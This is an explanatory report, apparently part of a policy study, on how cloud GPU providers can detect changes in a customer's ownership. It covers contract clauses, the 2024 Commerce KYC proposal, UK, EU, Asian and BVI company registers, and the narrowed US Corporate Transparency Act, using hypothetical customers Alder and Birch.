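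Commerce set no deadline for the customer's notice and no interval for re-verification, leaving both to the provider's assessment of risk. The provider was responsible for requiring its customers to give notice. It could have met the requirement by including a clause that gave customers 90 days to report a change and by re-verifying them every three years.

The proposal would have treated Alder and Birch differently. Alder is an English company, so it would have counted as a foreign customer whoever owned it. Birch is a Delaware company, and if its two founders are US citizens, the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. The provider would have had to establish this at signup, but the rest of the rule would then not have applied to Birch's account.

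According to the preamble, the provider would have had to verify Birch once a foreign beneficial owner joined the account. But Birch's account was exempt from the part of the rule that contained the procedure for learning of new owners. A careful provider would have asked all its customers to report new owners anyway, while one that did only the minimum might never have learned that the Chinese group had bought Birch.

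The rule also would not have applied if a US provider's Norwegian subsidiary had sold Alder its access, because Commerce did not count such foreign subsidiaries as US providers. A provider could have been exempted from the identification programme, including the notice procedure, by running an approved programme against abuse of its service. That programme had to take account of the provider's own mergers and acquisitions, but the text included nothing about its customers' mergers and acquisitions.

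Commerce estimated that a provider would need 274 hours on average to set up an identification programme and 91 hours a year to update and certify it. That is little time for a company that rents out thousands of GPUs, but the estimate covers the programme's paperwork and not a lawyer's time tracing each customer's owners.

### The proposal's status

The 2024 proposal appears never to have become law. In May 2026, the AGORA database of AI laws and policies still listed it, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as proposed and not enacted. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, had no cloud identification rules in the part that now holds Commerce's technology supply-chain regulations, where the proposal would have belonged.

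Commerce may still finish the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names three planned actions by BIS, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The list includes only the most important actions, so the proposal's absence doesn't prove that Commerce has withdrawn it. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI training reports, but the identity checks rest mainly on the 2021 order. For now, a provider that wants to hear about changes of owner has to require customers to report them in its contracts.

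### What a contract can require

Many contracts forbid a customer to assign the contract (transfer it to another company) without the provider's consent. Such a clause usually doesn't cover a share sale, because the same company still holds the contract. To cover share sales, the contract has to treat a change of control as an assignment or address it in a separate clause.

A change-of-control clause has to define which changes count. A good definition covers any direct or indirect change that takes an owner past a stated percentage, and any agreement that lets someone new choose the managers. A clause that mentioned only "control" would miss a purchase of 20 percent, and one limited to sales of the customer's own shares would miss the sale of Alder's holding LLC. A lower percentage means more notices, and a start-up that raises money every year might have to report every funding round. A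 provider could therefore ask customers to report small changes once a year and changes of control immediately.

A provider can require customers to report a sale before or after it happens. Advance notice gives the provider time to check the buyer and, under the November 2026 rule, to apply for a licence. Buyers and sellers often agree to keep their talks secret until they sign, so a customer may refuse to give notice before then. Most large deals close some weeks after signing, and a provider could reasonably ask for notice in that period.

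A customer can also break the clause without knowing it. Alder's directors are its founders, so they will know when they sell the holding LLC. But if Alder had four companies above it, the top one could change owners without Alder's staff hearing of it. The provider can address this by having the ultimate parent also agree to report ownership changes.

The remaining clauses let the provider act when it has doubts about a customer's ownership. An audit clause lets it demand current ownership documents within a set number of days, even if the customer has reported nothing. Other clauses let it suspend access while it waits for the documents, and terminate the contract if they are unsatisfactory or never arrive. The right to suspend needs its own wording, because a provider that cuts off 1,000 GPUs without that right may owe the customer damages.

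### Terms in use at AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic

Large providers' standard terms differ on this point. These terms change often and big customers negotiate their own, so the comparison applies only to the public 2025 versions.

The standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) agreement barred customers from assigning it without AWS's consent, but it contained no general duty to report a share sale. Customers promised that nobody who owned or controlled them was under sanctions or on a restricted-party list. If the Chinese group is not on any list, its purchase of Birch would not break that promise. AWS could still end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, but it might not learn of the sale.

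Google Cloud's standard terms came closer to an ownership-change trigger. A party that underwent a change of control, including through a share purchase, had to notify the other in writing within 30 days afterwards. Control meant more than 50 percent of the voting rights or equity. When the Chinese group buys founder C's stake in three steps, reaching 20, 30 and then 51 percent, only the last purchase would require notice. The deadline is also long enough for Birch's new owner to use 720,000 GPU-hours (1,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 30 days) before notice is due.

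In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic barred organisations from using its models if they are controlled by owners from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever the organisations themselves operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such places. If two Chinese companies held 30 and 20 percent of Alder, their combined 50 percent would meet the threshold in the suspended Affiliates Rule but not Anthropic's, though Anthropic could still find that they controlled Alder. The announcement set no deadline for reporting a sale, so a customer that became ineligible through one could keep using the models until Anthropic found out.

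### Notice duties for defence contractors and arms exporters

Two groups of US companies already have to tell the government when their owners change. The first is contractors with security clearances, which must report changes of ownership that affect control under 32 CFR part 117, the federal rule on protecting classified information in industry. When a contractor starts negotiating a merger with or takeover by a foreign buyer, it must notify the government agency that oversees its clearance, name the buyer and propose a way to limit the buyer's influence.

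The second group is companies that register with the State Department because they make or export military goods. Under 22 CFR 122.4, they must report a change of ownership within five days, in a notice signed by a senior officer (LegalFix, *Notification of changes in information furnished by registrants*). If the buyer is foreign, they must also report it at least 60 days beforehand, according to a State Department notice in the Federal Register (2024).

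| Company | Event to report | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with a clearance | Talks with a foreign buyer | When negotiations start | Can lose its clearance |
| Registered arms exporter | Sale to a foreign buyer | At least 60 days before, and within 5 days after | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Registered arms exporter | Other change of ownership | Within 5 days after | Civil and criminal penalties |
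| Cloud customer under the 2024 proposal | New beneficial owner | None stated | Left to the provider |
| Google Cloud customer, 2025 terms | Change of control | Within 30 days after | Breach of contract |

Companies have reason to comply with these duties because they need something from the government. A contractor that loses its clearance can't do classified work, which may be most of its business. An arms exporter must renew its State Department registration every year, according to the eCFR, and when a sale moves its licensed agreements to a new US company, the parties must sign amendments. According to FindLaw's *Notification of changes in information furnished by registrants*, the amendments are due within 60 days of the notification unless the department allows more time, and any agreement the parties don't amend "may be considered invalid".

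A cloud provider could copy some of this by having a senior officer of each large customer confirm the ownership record every year, and letting the GPU quota lapse if the confirmation doesn't arrive. Someone at Alder would then have to look at the list of owners even if no one there remembered the notice clause. But a provider can't prosecute anyone, and the threat of losing access is less of a deterrent to a buyer who wants only a few months of computing power.

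### Honest and dishonest customers

If the founders of Birch sell to a buyer with nothing to hide, the clause requiring the company to report changes of ownership will probably work. The buyer's lawyers read the company's main contracts before the purchase, find the clause and tell their client to notify the provider. Self-reporting therefore suits ordinary takeovers, in which the buyer isn't seeking access to GPUs.

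A buyer who wants a customer company's GPUs and knows that the provider would refuse him has a strong reason not to report the purchase. Some commenters on an earlier version of the Commerce proposal objected that the people it targeted were skilled enough to avoid identity checks altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security went ahead anyway. The objection also applies to requirements to report ownership changes, because a customer willing to lie about its owners will not report a new one.

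Even so, a duty to report makes it easier for the provider to act when a customer stays silent. Suppose the provider learns from a press article in October that the Chinese group bought Birch in February. Without a reporting clause, Birch may not have breached the contract, and the provider has to rely on export law or a general right to end the agreement, perhaps with 30 days' notice. If the contract has the clause, the provider needs to show only that Birch was sold and gave no notice, and it can suspend access the same day without proving what the new owner did with the GPUs.

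The clause gives no such help if the ownership record was false at the start. If founder D was already a nominee when Birch signed up, Birch had no change to report and did not break the clause. The contract should therefore also have the customer promise that its original ownership record is true and complete, and that it names anyone on whose behalf an owner holds a stake.

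## Detecting a change of owner in company registers outside the United States

If a customer doesn't report that it has been sold, the provider has to learn of the sale from a record that someone else keeps. The obvious one is the company register of the country where the customer is incorporated.

A register can trigger re-checks only if companies are required to report changes of owner and do so soon after the change. Cloud providers, not just banks and police, must be allowed to read the filings. The registry should also publish them as a feed or bulk file that software can monitor. Looking up 5,000 business customers by hand just once, at five minutes each, would take a provider more than 400 hours.

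Many countries keep a record of each company's shareholders, which is often public, and a separate record of its beneficial owners, which is often closed to the public. The shareholder record would show a sale like Birch's, but only the beneficial ownership record can reveal one like Alder's. Birch itself is a Delaware company, so none of the registers in this section covers it.

### Who appears on the UK register

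Companies House, the UK's company registrar, publishes a register of people with significant control (PSCs). Under the government's guidance, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), a PSC is an individual who meets at least one of five conditions:

1. holding more than 25 percent of the shares, directly or indirectly
2. holding more than 25 percent of the voting rights, directly or indirectly
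3. having the right to appoint or remove a majority of the directors
4. otherwise having or exercising significant influence or control
5. having or exercising such influence over a trust or firm that itself meets one of the other conditions

An owner with exactly 25 percent meets FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner but not the UK's share or voting test. The UK register also gives stakes only in bands. According to *Summary guidance for companies* (2025), these are over 25 and up to 50 percent, over 50 and under 75 percent, and 75 percent or more. An owner whose stake falls from 49 to 26 percent stays in the same band.

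Some UK companies have no PSC entry. Companies with shares on a regulated market instead follow stock-exchange disclosure rules, which apply from 3 percent of the votes. Foreign companies with a UK branch don't report PSCs either.

### Alder's entry before the sale

Both founders' stakes in Alder are indirect. The *Companies Act 2006* counts an indirect stake only if the person has a "majority stake" in the company that holds the shares, or in each company in a chain that leads to the shares. A majority stake usually means a majority of the votes, but having the right to appoint most of the board or exercising dominant influence also counts.

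If voting rights are proportional to ownership, founder A's 60 percent is a majority stake in the holding LLC, so the register attributes all of the LLC's Alder shares to him and lists his holding as "75% or more". Founder B's 40 percent is not a majority stake, so he does not appear in the register unless the two founders have an arrangement to vote together, although he is a beneficial owner under FinCEN's definition.

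The provider should therefore save Alder's PSC entry at signup, next to its own ownership record. Otherwise, when it later compares the register with that record, it might mistake founder B's absence from the register for a sale.

### What the register should show after the sale

When the Chinese group buys the holding LLC, founder A stops being a PSC, and Alder has to report the change. The entry that replaces his depends on who owns the group.

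Alder can't list the LLC as an owner, because the register accepts a company as an owner only if it is a "relevant legal entity". Such an entity either reports its own PSCs to Companies House or has voting shares that trade on a regulated market in the UK or the European Economic Area, or on specified markets in Switzerland, the United States, Japan and Israel. Markets in Hong Kong and mainland China don't qualify. Alder must follow the chain of majority owners upward until it reaches an individual or a relevant legal entity.

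| Who stands behind the holding LLC | New entry on Alder's record | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| One person with 55% of the votes in the group's top company | That person, with 75% or more of Alder | Name, nationality, country of residence |
| A top company whose voting shares trade on a specified US market | The top company | Name, principal office, governing law |
| A top company listed in Hong Kong or Shanghai, with no majority owner | A statement that Alder has no PSC | Control has changed, but not who has it |
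| A Chinese government body with a majority | The government body | Name and principal office |
| A new English company that the group set up for the purchase | The English company | Its registration number, which leads to its own record |

The third row is the hardest to interpret. Suppose the group's largest shareholder has 15 percent and nobody exercises dominant influence over the group. Once Alder has taken reasonable steps and found nobody who qualifies, it must report this to Companies House. The register then shows no connection to China. But a company that had one controlling owner last month and has none today has had a change of control, which is enough for the provider to ask Alder for its ownership documents.

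In the last row, the entry names only the first relevant legal entity in the chain. A provider that screened only the name on Alder's record would find a clean English company with no history. The provider also has to look up that company's PSCs, and repeat the step until it reaches an individual, a listed company or a "no PSC" statement.

### Partial purchases that the register misses

If the Chinese group buys only founder B's 40 percent of the LLC, the UK register does not change. Founder A keeps his majority, and neither founder B nor the group is listed in it. Yet the provider would have to report this stake to a chip supplier under Note 3 of the November 2026 rule.

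A smaller purchase from founder A would have a larger effect. If the group buys 20 of his 60 points, the LLC is split 40/40/20 and nobody has a majority. Founder A's entry ends, and Alder reports that it has no PSC. If the group then buys another 10 points from him, the register doesn't change. Once it buys 21 more and reaches 51 percent, Alder has to look for an owner again, this time inside the group.

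The register gives an early warning only if the buyer takes shares from the majority owner, not the minority owner. A provider that needs to know about minority stakes in a holding company has to get that information from the customer.

### How soon the filing arrives

Under *Summary guidance for companies*, a UK company must update Companies House within 14 days of having confirmation of a change. If it knows or has cause to believe that someone has become a person with significant control (PSC), the fuller guidance requires it to report this within 14 days, even without confirmation, and to send the person a notice asking for details. The person has a month to answer. Until November 2025, companies also had to keep their own PSC registers, according to Companies House's *Changes to company registers*.

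The 14 days start when the company learns of the change, which in Alder's case would be the day of the sale. A company at the end of a longer chain might hear of a sale only from its new PSC, who must come forward within a month if the company has not reported him. If the sale closed on 1 February 2027, he would have until 1 March to come forward and the company until 15 March to report him, six weeks after the sale.

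A company that fails without a reasonable excuse to file accurate PSC information commits a criminal offence, punishable by up to two years in prison. It must also confirm once a year that its information on the register is accurate, which gives the provider a second chance to catch a change that Alder forgot to report.

### Identity verification

Since 18 November 2025, people with significant control (PSCs) and directors have had to prove their identity, either through the government's online login or through an authorised firm such as an accountant. A new PSC of an existing company has 14 days to do so, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Existing PSCs and directors had deadlines spread over the following year. According to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026),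 by 11 November 2026 the registrar had verified 4.54 million PSC appointments and 85.55 percent of all the appointments then due, including directors.

Identity verification makes it harder to register an invented person as Alder's new owner. It doesn't prove that the person owns Alder, since a nominee with a real passport can pass. It also doesn't yet apply to companies registered as owners, so the English company in the table above wouldn't need to be verified.

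A missed verification deadline is useful evidence in itself. Companies House plans to note on the public register when someone fails to verify in time. A provider might re-screen a customer whose new owner is two months late, even if the owner's name raises no concerns.

### Monitoring the UK register by machine

Companies House publishes a free file of every PSC entry, *People with significant control (PSC)*. It replaces the file each morning before 10am with data up to the end of the previous day. A provider can download the file daily and compare its customers' entries with those from the day before.

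The registrar also runs a live feed. A provider's software keeps a connection open and receives each change as it happens. According to Companies House's *Getting started with the streaming API*, every event has a number called a timepoint. If the connection drops, the software reconnects with the last timepoint it processed and receives what it missed, unless the timepoint is too old. Each account can have two connections open at once.

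The live feed is hardly better than the daily file for this purpose, because it saves a day at most and the company may have taken six weeks to report the change.

The software should ignore most changes. Identity verification has led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, and a corrected address, for example, is no reason to re-screen a customer. The software should flag a new PSC, an end date on an existing one, and a change in the nature of control, such as a move to a lower band. Companies House publishes "no PSC" statements in a separate stream, so a provider that followed only the main PSC stream would see that founder A had left but not that Alder had reported nobody in his place.

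Companies House defines the "notified" date in the feed as the day it was told about the PSC. To find out whether the sale came before or after a shipment of chips, the provider should open the filing, which gives the date the person became a PSC.

Other streams cover company officers and charges, which are a lender's claims on a company's assets. A buyer who replaces Alder's directors has to file the new names. If a Chinese lender took control through a secured loan, the charge might appear in the charges stream even though no shares had been transferred.

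### The European Union after the 2022 judgment

An EU directive of 2018 opened member states' beneficial ownership registers to the general public. On 22 November 2022, the Court of Justice struck down that provision in two Luxembourg cases, including C-37/20. The court held that public access interfered with owners' privacy and data protection rights more than the fight against money laundering required. According to FEBIS's *Beneficial ownership*, members of the public then had to show a legitimate interest to gain access.

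Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* traces the legitimate interest test to an earlier EU directive, which gave little detail on how to apply it, and describes the resulting access regimes as "ineffective in practice". According to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, practice still varied widely before the latest reform. France and Spain gave general access to people who had proven a legitimate interest, most other countries decided request by request, and Finland and Lithuania offered both.

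The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering package consists mainly of a directive, which member states must write into national law, and a regulation, which applies directly. According to the European Union's *Transposition* (2024), member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the directive's articles on who may read the registers and have until 10 July 2027 to adopt most of the rest. The regulation sets out who counts as a beneficial owner and when companies must report changes. It applies from 10 July 2027, according to Lexgo's *European Union* (2026).

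### Whether a cloud provider qualifies for access

Banks, auditors and other "obliged entities" can read the registers to run the anti-money-laundering checks required of them, but cloud providers are not obliged entities.

The provider would therefore have to show a legitimate interest. Under the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), that means an interest in preventing and combating money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, or terrorist financing. The article presumes that several groups have this interest, including journalists and campaign groups working on these subjects, and anyone who is likely to enter into a transaction with a company and wants to prevent the transaction from being linked to money laundering or the crimes behind it.

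The provider has the best chance of qualifying under this last group, since renting GPUs to a company is a transaction. But the provider wants to know whether the customer has a Chinese parent, and a Chinese group that buys a Dutch company with legally obtained money isn't laundering money. A breach of the US remote access rule is an offence under US law, but it isn't clearly one of the crimes the directive covers. A provider that applied for access on export-control grounds alone would probably fail.

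The provider would have a better case if it suspected that the buyer was under EU sanctions, because in 2024 the EU made breaching its sanctions a crime and added this to the offences whose proceeds can be laundered. But the application would then concern only one customer and one suspicion, and the provider would need some other reason to suspect that customer first.

The registers consider who is applying as well as why. The European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024) tells them to consider the applicant's function or occupation, which favours a journalist over a cloud company's compliance officer. Italy's government went further in a draft decree of October 2025, which would require private individuals, including journalists, to show a specific legal interest, according to Mondaq's *Towards the transposition of the sixth EU directive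 on beneficial ownership*.

It is easier to get the information from the customer. A company can generally get its own entry from the register, so the provider's contract can require a new official extract every year and after any change. Public trade registers also help. In Germany, for instance, anyone can read the list of shareholders of a GmbH, the common form of private company. The notary who handles a share transfer files a new list, which would reveal a sale like Birch's but not one like Alder's.

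### What the EU rules will require companies to file

From July 2027, the European Union's *Obligations of legal entities* (2024) will require companies to report any change in their beneficial owners "without undue delay" and within 28 calendar days. Until then, national deadlines apply. Belgium's is one month, according to Lexgo's *The new EU AML legislation*, so the deadline there will change little.

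The threshold will be 25 percent or more, whereas many countries now use more than 25 percent. To calculate indirect ownership, the regulation generally multiplies the stakes along each chain and adds the results, with separate rules for control. If Alder were a Dutch company, founder B would be listed as an owner with 40 percent, and a sale of his stake would have to be reported to the register. The EU record will then show more than the British one about minority stakes in a holding company, but the provider will be unable to read it.

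The registers will also hold information on nominee arrangements, according to the European Union's *Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024). A company that has no beneficial owner, or can't identify one, will have to file a statement saying so and give details of its senior managers.

Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) notes that the registers must hold their data in machine-readable form. In January 2026 the European Commission was consulting on a common format for companies' submissions, according to CCCI's *Public Consultation of the European Commission* (2026), a circular from the Cyprus chamber of commerce. A common format would make cross-border searches easier. But outsiders would still have no feed, so a provider could not monitor its Dutch and German customers as it can its British ones.

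### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore's registrar, ACRA, keeps the official list of shareholders of every private company. A share transfer takes effect only when ACRA updates that list, and anyone can buy a company profile that includes the list. If Birch were a Singapore company, its sale would therefore appear in its profile almost at once.

Singapore companies also report their controllers, meaning anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes or with significant control, to a central register that only public authorities can read. A company must file within two business days of updating its own record of controllers. If Alder were a Singapore company, the sale of its holding LLC would appear in this register, but the public profile would still list the LLC. Since 2025, the public record has also had to show when a director or shareholder is a nominee, though it does not show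 whom they represent.

Hong Kong companies keep a register of significant controllers at their own premises or another address in the city. The threshold is again more than 25 percent. A company has seven days to enter a controller's details after confirming them. It files nothing with the government, and only law enforcement officers and certain other officials can demand to see the register.

Hong Kong's public record is slower than Singapore's. A private company doesn't have to file each share transfer separately. It lists its shareholders in an annual return, due within 42 days of the anniversary of its incorporation. If the owner of a company with a 1 March anniversary sells it on 2 March 2027, the new shareholder need not appear until the return due by 12 April 2028, more than 13 months later. The company has 15 days to report new directors, so a change of directors is often the earlier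 sign of a sale. The registry offers a paid alert service for new filings.

### The British Virgin Islands and China

A group that wants privacy can own the customer through a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI). Since January 2025, new BVI companies have had to file their shareholders and beneficial owners with the local registrar and report changes within 30 days. The threshold for beneficial ownership is 10 percent, lower than in any other register covered here. But the registrar does not make either filing public, and the government planned to give outsiders access only if they had a legitimate interest, much as in the EU.

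If a customer's ownership chain includes a British Virgin Islands (BVI) company, a provider cannot tell from public records who owns that company or whether it is later sold. The provider can still refuse to approve such a structure unless the customer supplies certified registers of members and agrees to renew them.

China has required most companies to report their beneficial owners since November 2024, and existing companies had a year to comply. A beneficial owner is someone who holds at least 25 percent of the equity, income rights or votes, or who actually controls the company. Companies have 30 days to report a change. Authorities can use the data, and financial institutions can use it for money-laundering checks. The public can use a separate company database, though it can be hard to reach from abroad. It lists the shareholders of limited liability companies but generally only the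 founders of joint-stock companies.

A provider would mostly use the Chinese records after it has found a sale. They would not have shown that Alder's LLC had a new owner, but they can help the provider establish which company is at the top of the buying group and whether a listed company owns part of it.

### Legal entity identifiers and commercial databases

A company's legal entity identifier (LEI) record can include its direct and ultimate parents, defined as the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which runs the system, asks each holder for this information, publishes the full data for free and updates the files several times a day.

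The information in those files can be much older. Companies renew their LEI once a year, and a company that forgets to report a new parent between renewals may show the old one for months. A company can also let its LEI lapse, or decline to name a parent on certain grounds. A 30 percent owner would usually not appear, because it does not consolidate the company in its accounts. Alder has no LEI, so its sale would not appear in the files. But a provider could require an LEI from its largest customers and re-screen them when a new parent appears or the record lapses.

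Commercial databases such as Moody's Orbis and Dun & Bradstreet combine company registers, annual reports and other sources into ownership trees, and some send an alert when a tree changes. Vendors often advertise daily updates, but this describes the database as a whole, and a particular link in Alder's tree may rest on an annual return from the year before. A provider comparing vendors should ask for the source and date of each link.

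These databases are most useful when they include news of mergers and acquisitions, because a buyer may announce a purchase weeks before anyone has to file it. They are weakest for small private companies, whose sales rarely make the news. Using them also does not avoid the EU's access rules, which give vendors of anti-money-laundering products access to the EU registers only if they supply the resulting products solely to obliged entities and authorities.

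### The registers compared

Only the UK offers all four features. The rows for Singapore, Hong Kong, the BVI and China reflect the rules as of 2025, so a provider should check them against the registries' current guidance before building a trigger on them.

| Jurisdiction and record | Threshold | Deadline for a change | Who can read it | Machine-readable updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, PSCs | More than 25%, or control | 14 days after the company has confirmation, or has cause to believe there is a new PSC | Anyone | Free daily file and live feed |
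| EU, beneficial owners, until July 2027 | More than 25% in many countries | National rules; one month in Belgium | Authorities, obliged entities, people with a legitimate interest | No common feed |
| EU, beneficial owners, from 10 July 2027 | 25% or more, or control | At most 28 days | Same | Machine-readable registers, but no feed for outsiders |
| Singapore, shareholders | Any stake | Transfer takes effect when ACRA records it | Anyone, for a fee | Paid data services |
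| Singapore, controllers | More than 25%, or control | 2 business days after the company updates its own record | Authorities | None for outsiders |
| Hong Kong, shareholders | Any stake | Annual return, within 42 days of the anniversary | Anyone, for a fee | Paid alerts on new filings |
| Hong Kong, controllers | More than 25%, or control | 7 days to update the company's own record; no filing | Law enforcement and certain other officials | None |
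| BVI, beneficial owners | 10% or more, or control | 30 days | Authorities; planned access for people with a legitimate interest | None for outsiders |
| China, beneficial owners | 25% or more, or control | 30 days | Authorities, and financial institutions for money-laundering checks | None for outsiders |

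## Detecting a change of owner in a US company after the Corporate Transparency Act was narrowed

Birch LLC is a Delaware company, and the United States has no public register of who owns private companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, created a non-public register by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners, and any later changes, to FinCEN. The Treasury has since exempted every company formed in the United States. The exemption affected investigators more than cloud providers, who could never search the register, but providers still need another way to learn that someone has bought Birch.

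### What the Act first required

FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) put the Act into effect from 1 January 2024. It covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by a filing with a US state, and foreign companies registered to do business in one. Each company had to give FinCEN the names, dates of birth, addresses and identity documents of its beneficial owners.

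As in the first section, a beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control or owned at least 25 percent of the company. Options counted as if the holder had already exercised them, so a buyer with 20 percent of Birch and an option on another 10 percent would have counted as owning 30 percent. Anyone who could appoint or remove a senior officer had substantial control. Birch would therefore have had to report the people behind the Chinese lender in the first section, which chose the company's manager but owned none of it.

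A company had 30 days to report a change, so if the Chinese group bought Birch on 1 February 2027, Birch would have had until 3 March to report its new owners. The same deadline would have applied to Alder's holding LLC, but Alder Ltd would have had to file only if it had registered to do business in a US state.

The Corporate Transparency Act, like the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, called for companies to report individuals rather than their ultimate parent, so even a correct report might not have named the Chinese group.

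The Act also exempted 23 kinds of company, including listed companies, banks and "large operating companies". The last group covered companies with an office in the United States, more than 20 full-time employees there and more than $5 million in annual US sales. Birch might have qualified, because 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each cost about $17.5 million a year, and a company that can pay this from its own sales is probably large enough. A start-up that paid for its GPUs with investors' money would have had to file.

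Even so, the rule covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

### How the Treasury narrowed it

Companies that already existed when the rule took effect had until 1 January 2025 to file. In December 2024 a federal court in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, and in January another Texas court suspended the rule's effective date. After the last of these orders was lifted on 18 February 2025, FinCEN gave most companies until 21 March to file. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies.

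FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on 26 March 2025, then removed companies formed in the United States from the definition of a reporting company. Foreign companies still had to report, but they could leave out owners who were US persons.

The Treasury made these exemptions permanent in a final rule announced on 11 August 2026 and effective 14 August. The rule also lets foreign companies omit from their reports any US persons who helped them register, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026).

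Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to file, and some of those are exempt. Bisanz and colleagues put their number at about 20,000, or roughly one in 1,600 of the companies originally covered. A company in this group with only US owners must still file a report about itself, without listing its owners, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains.

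The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. If the Chinese group buys Birch through a new Delaware company, neither Birch nor the new company has to report anything. If the group instead uses a Hong Kong company that registers to do business in California, the Hong Kong company has to report its non-US owners. A buyer can therefore avoid reporting by forming a Delaware company, which costs around a hundred dollars.

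### The deletion of earlier reports

US companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. That is less than half the number of companies originally covered, so the database was far from complete when the Treasury stopped enforcement.

FinCEN plans to delete the information it holds on domestic companies and US persons all at once. It will identify US persons partly by the documents they supplied, such as a US passport or driver's licence. It will announce when it has finished but will not confirm whether it has deleted a particular company's data, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). Information about US persons in reports filed after 10 February 2027 will stay in the database.

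If Birch filed a report in 2024, the sweep should remove it. An investigator who learned in 2028 that a Singapore company owned 20 percent of Birch could then not use FinCEN's records to check whether the founders had owned all of Birch in 2024. A provider that kept its own dated ownership record would still have the founders' original percentages.

### The Treasury's reasons and its critics

The Treasury's main argument was cost. In 2022 FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on first reports in the first year, and that reports of changes would cost $2.3 billion a year once the system was running. The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree to the exemption,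 and both did.

FinCEN said that most small domestic businesses are legitimate, and that banks would still ask for owners' names when a company opens an account. It also acknowledged that the exemption could create risks of illicit finance. It could not estimate the value of the lost information.

Critics answer that Congress had already weighed the cost and chosen to cover ordinary domestic companies. The Treasury replied in the final rule that the Act calls for a "balancing test" between useful information and the burden on business, as quoted by Leddy in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. told Leddy that the exemption covers more than 99 percent of companies and frustrates investigations of drug cartels' finances.

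The Treasury's argument is weakest for foreign-owned domestic companies. FinCEN kept the reporting duty for foreign companies because of the national security risks they pose, and it cited parts of the Act that treat foreign ownership as a reason for stricter rules. But it exempted all domestic companies, including those with foreign owners. The Treasury could have limited the exemption to companies owned entirely by US persons, which would have spared most small businesses and still required Birch to report its sale to the Chinese group.

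### The court cases

The Act itself has survived in court so far. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress had the power to pass it. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and more than two dozen Republican attorneys general supported the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). The petition was still pending in August 2026.

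Other cases challenge the exemptions. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026. They argue that Congress did not authorise the Treasury to exempt 99.9 percent of businesses, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). Delaware, where Birch and Alder's holding LLC were formed, is one of the plaintiffs. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have brought a separate case, arguing that the government has to collect the records beforehand because investigators can't know in advance which companies they will need to investigate.

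The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while their case proceeds. It isn't clear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win, domestic companies might have to file again. *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, identifies a smaller fault in the final rule, which took effect without the required 60-day wait. Those 60 days have now passed.

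For now, Birch has no duty to report.

### Who could search the database

FinCEN's December 2023 access rule follows the Act's list of who may use the database. Federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement could search it. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, and foreign authorities had to go through a US agency. Banks and other financial institutions could look up a customer to meet their due diligence duties, if the customer consented. Financial regulators and Treasury staff also had access.

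Even official users found the proposed terms restrictive. Forty-two attorneys general complained that the terms would impede state and local investigations, according to *Coalition of Attorneys General Urge Federal Treasury Bureau*, a release from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

Cloud providers were not on the list. A provider could not have searched for Birch even with the founders' consent, because the consent route was open only to financial institutions. The narrowing therefore took away no access that a provider had. It cost providers four indirect benefits:

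- **Checks by authorities.** An export enforcement agent who suspected that the Chinese group had bought Birch could have looked up its owners. The agent could not freely have passed the answer to the provider, but might have acted against Birch.
- **Checks by banks.** Birch's bank could have compared the owners that Birch gave it with the owners on file at FinCEN. FinCEN planned to admit banks last, so few if any probably ever did this.
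- **Penalties.** A company that wilfully filed false information, or failed to report a change, risked a civil penalty of $500 a day before adjustment for inflation. Criminal penalties went up to a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.
- **A report to ask for.** Nothing in the Act stopped a company from showing others its own report. A provider could have required Birch to hand over a copy every year and after every change.

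The copy would probably have been the most useful to a provider, because Birch would have risked prosecution if it was false. The civil penalty for failing to report for a year would have been about $182,500, roughly 1 percent of what Birch would pay for its GPUs at $2 an hour. The threat of prison might have mattered more to a founder asked to stay on as a nominee.

### What banks still collect

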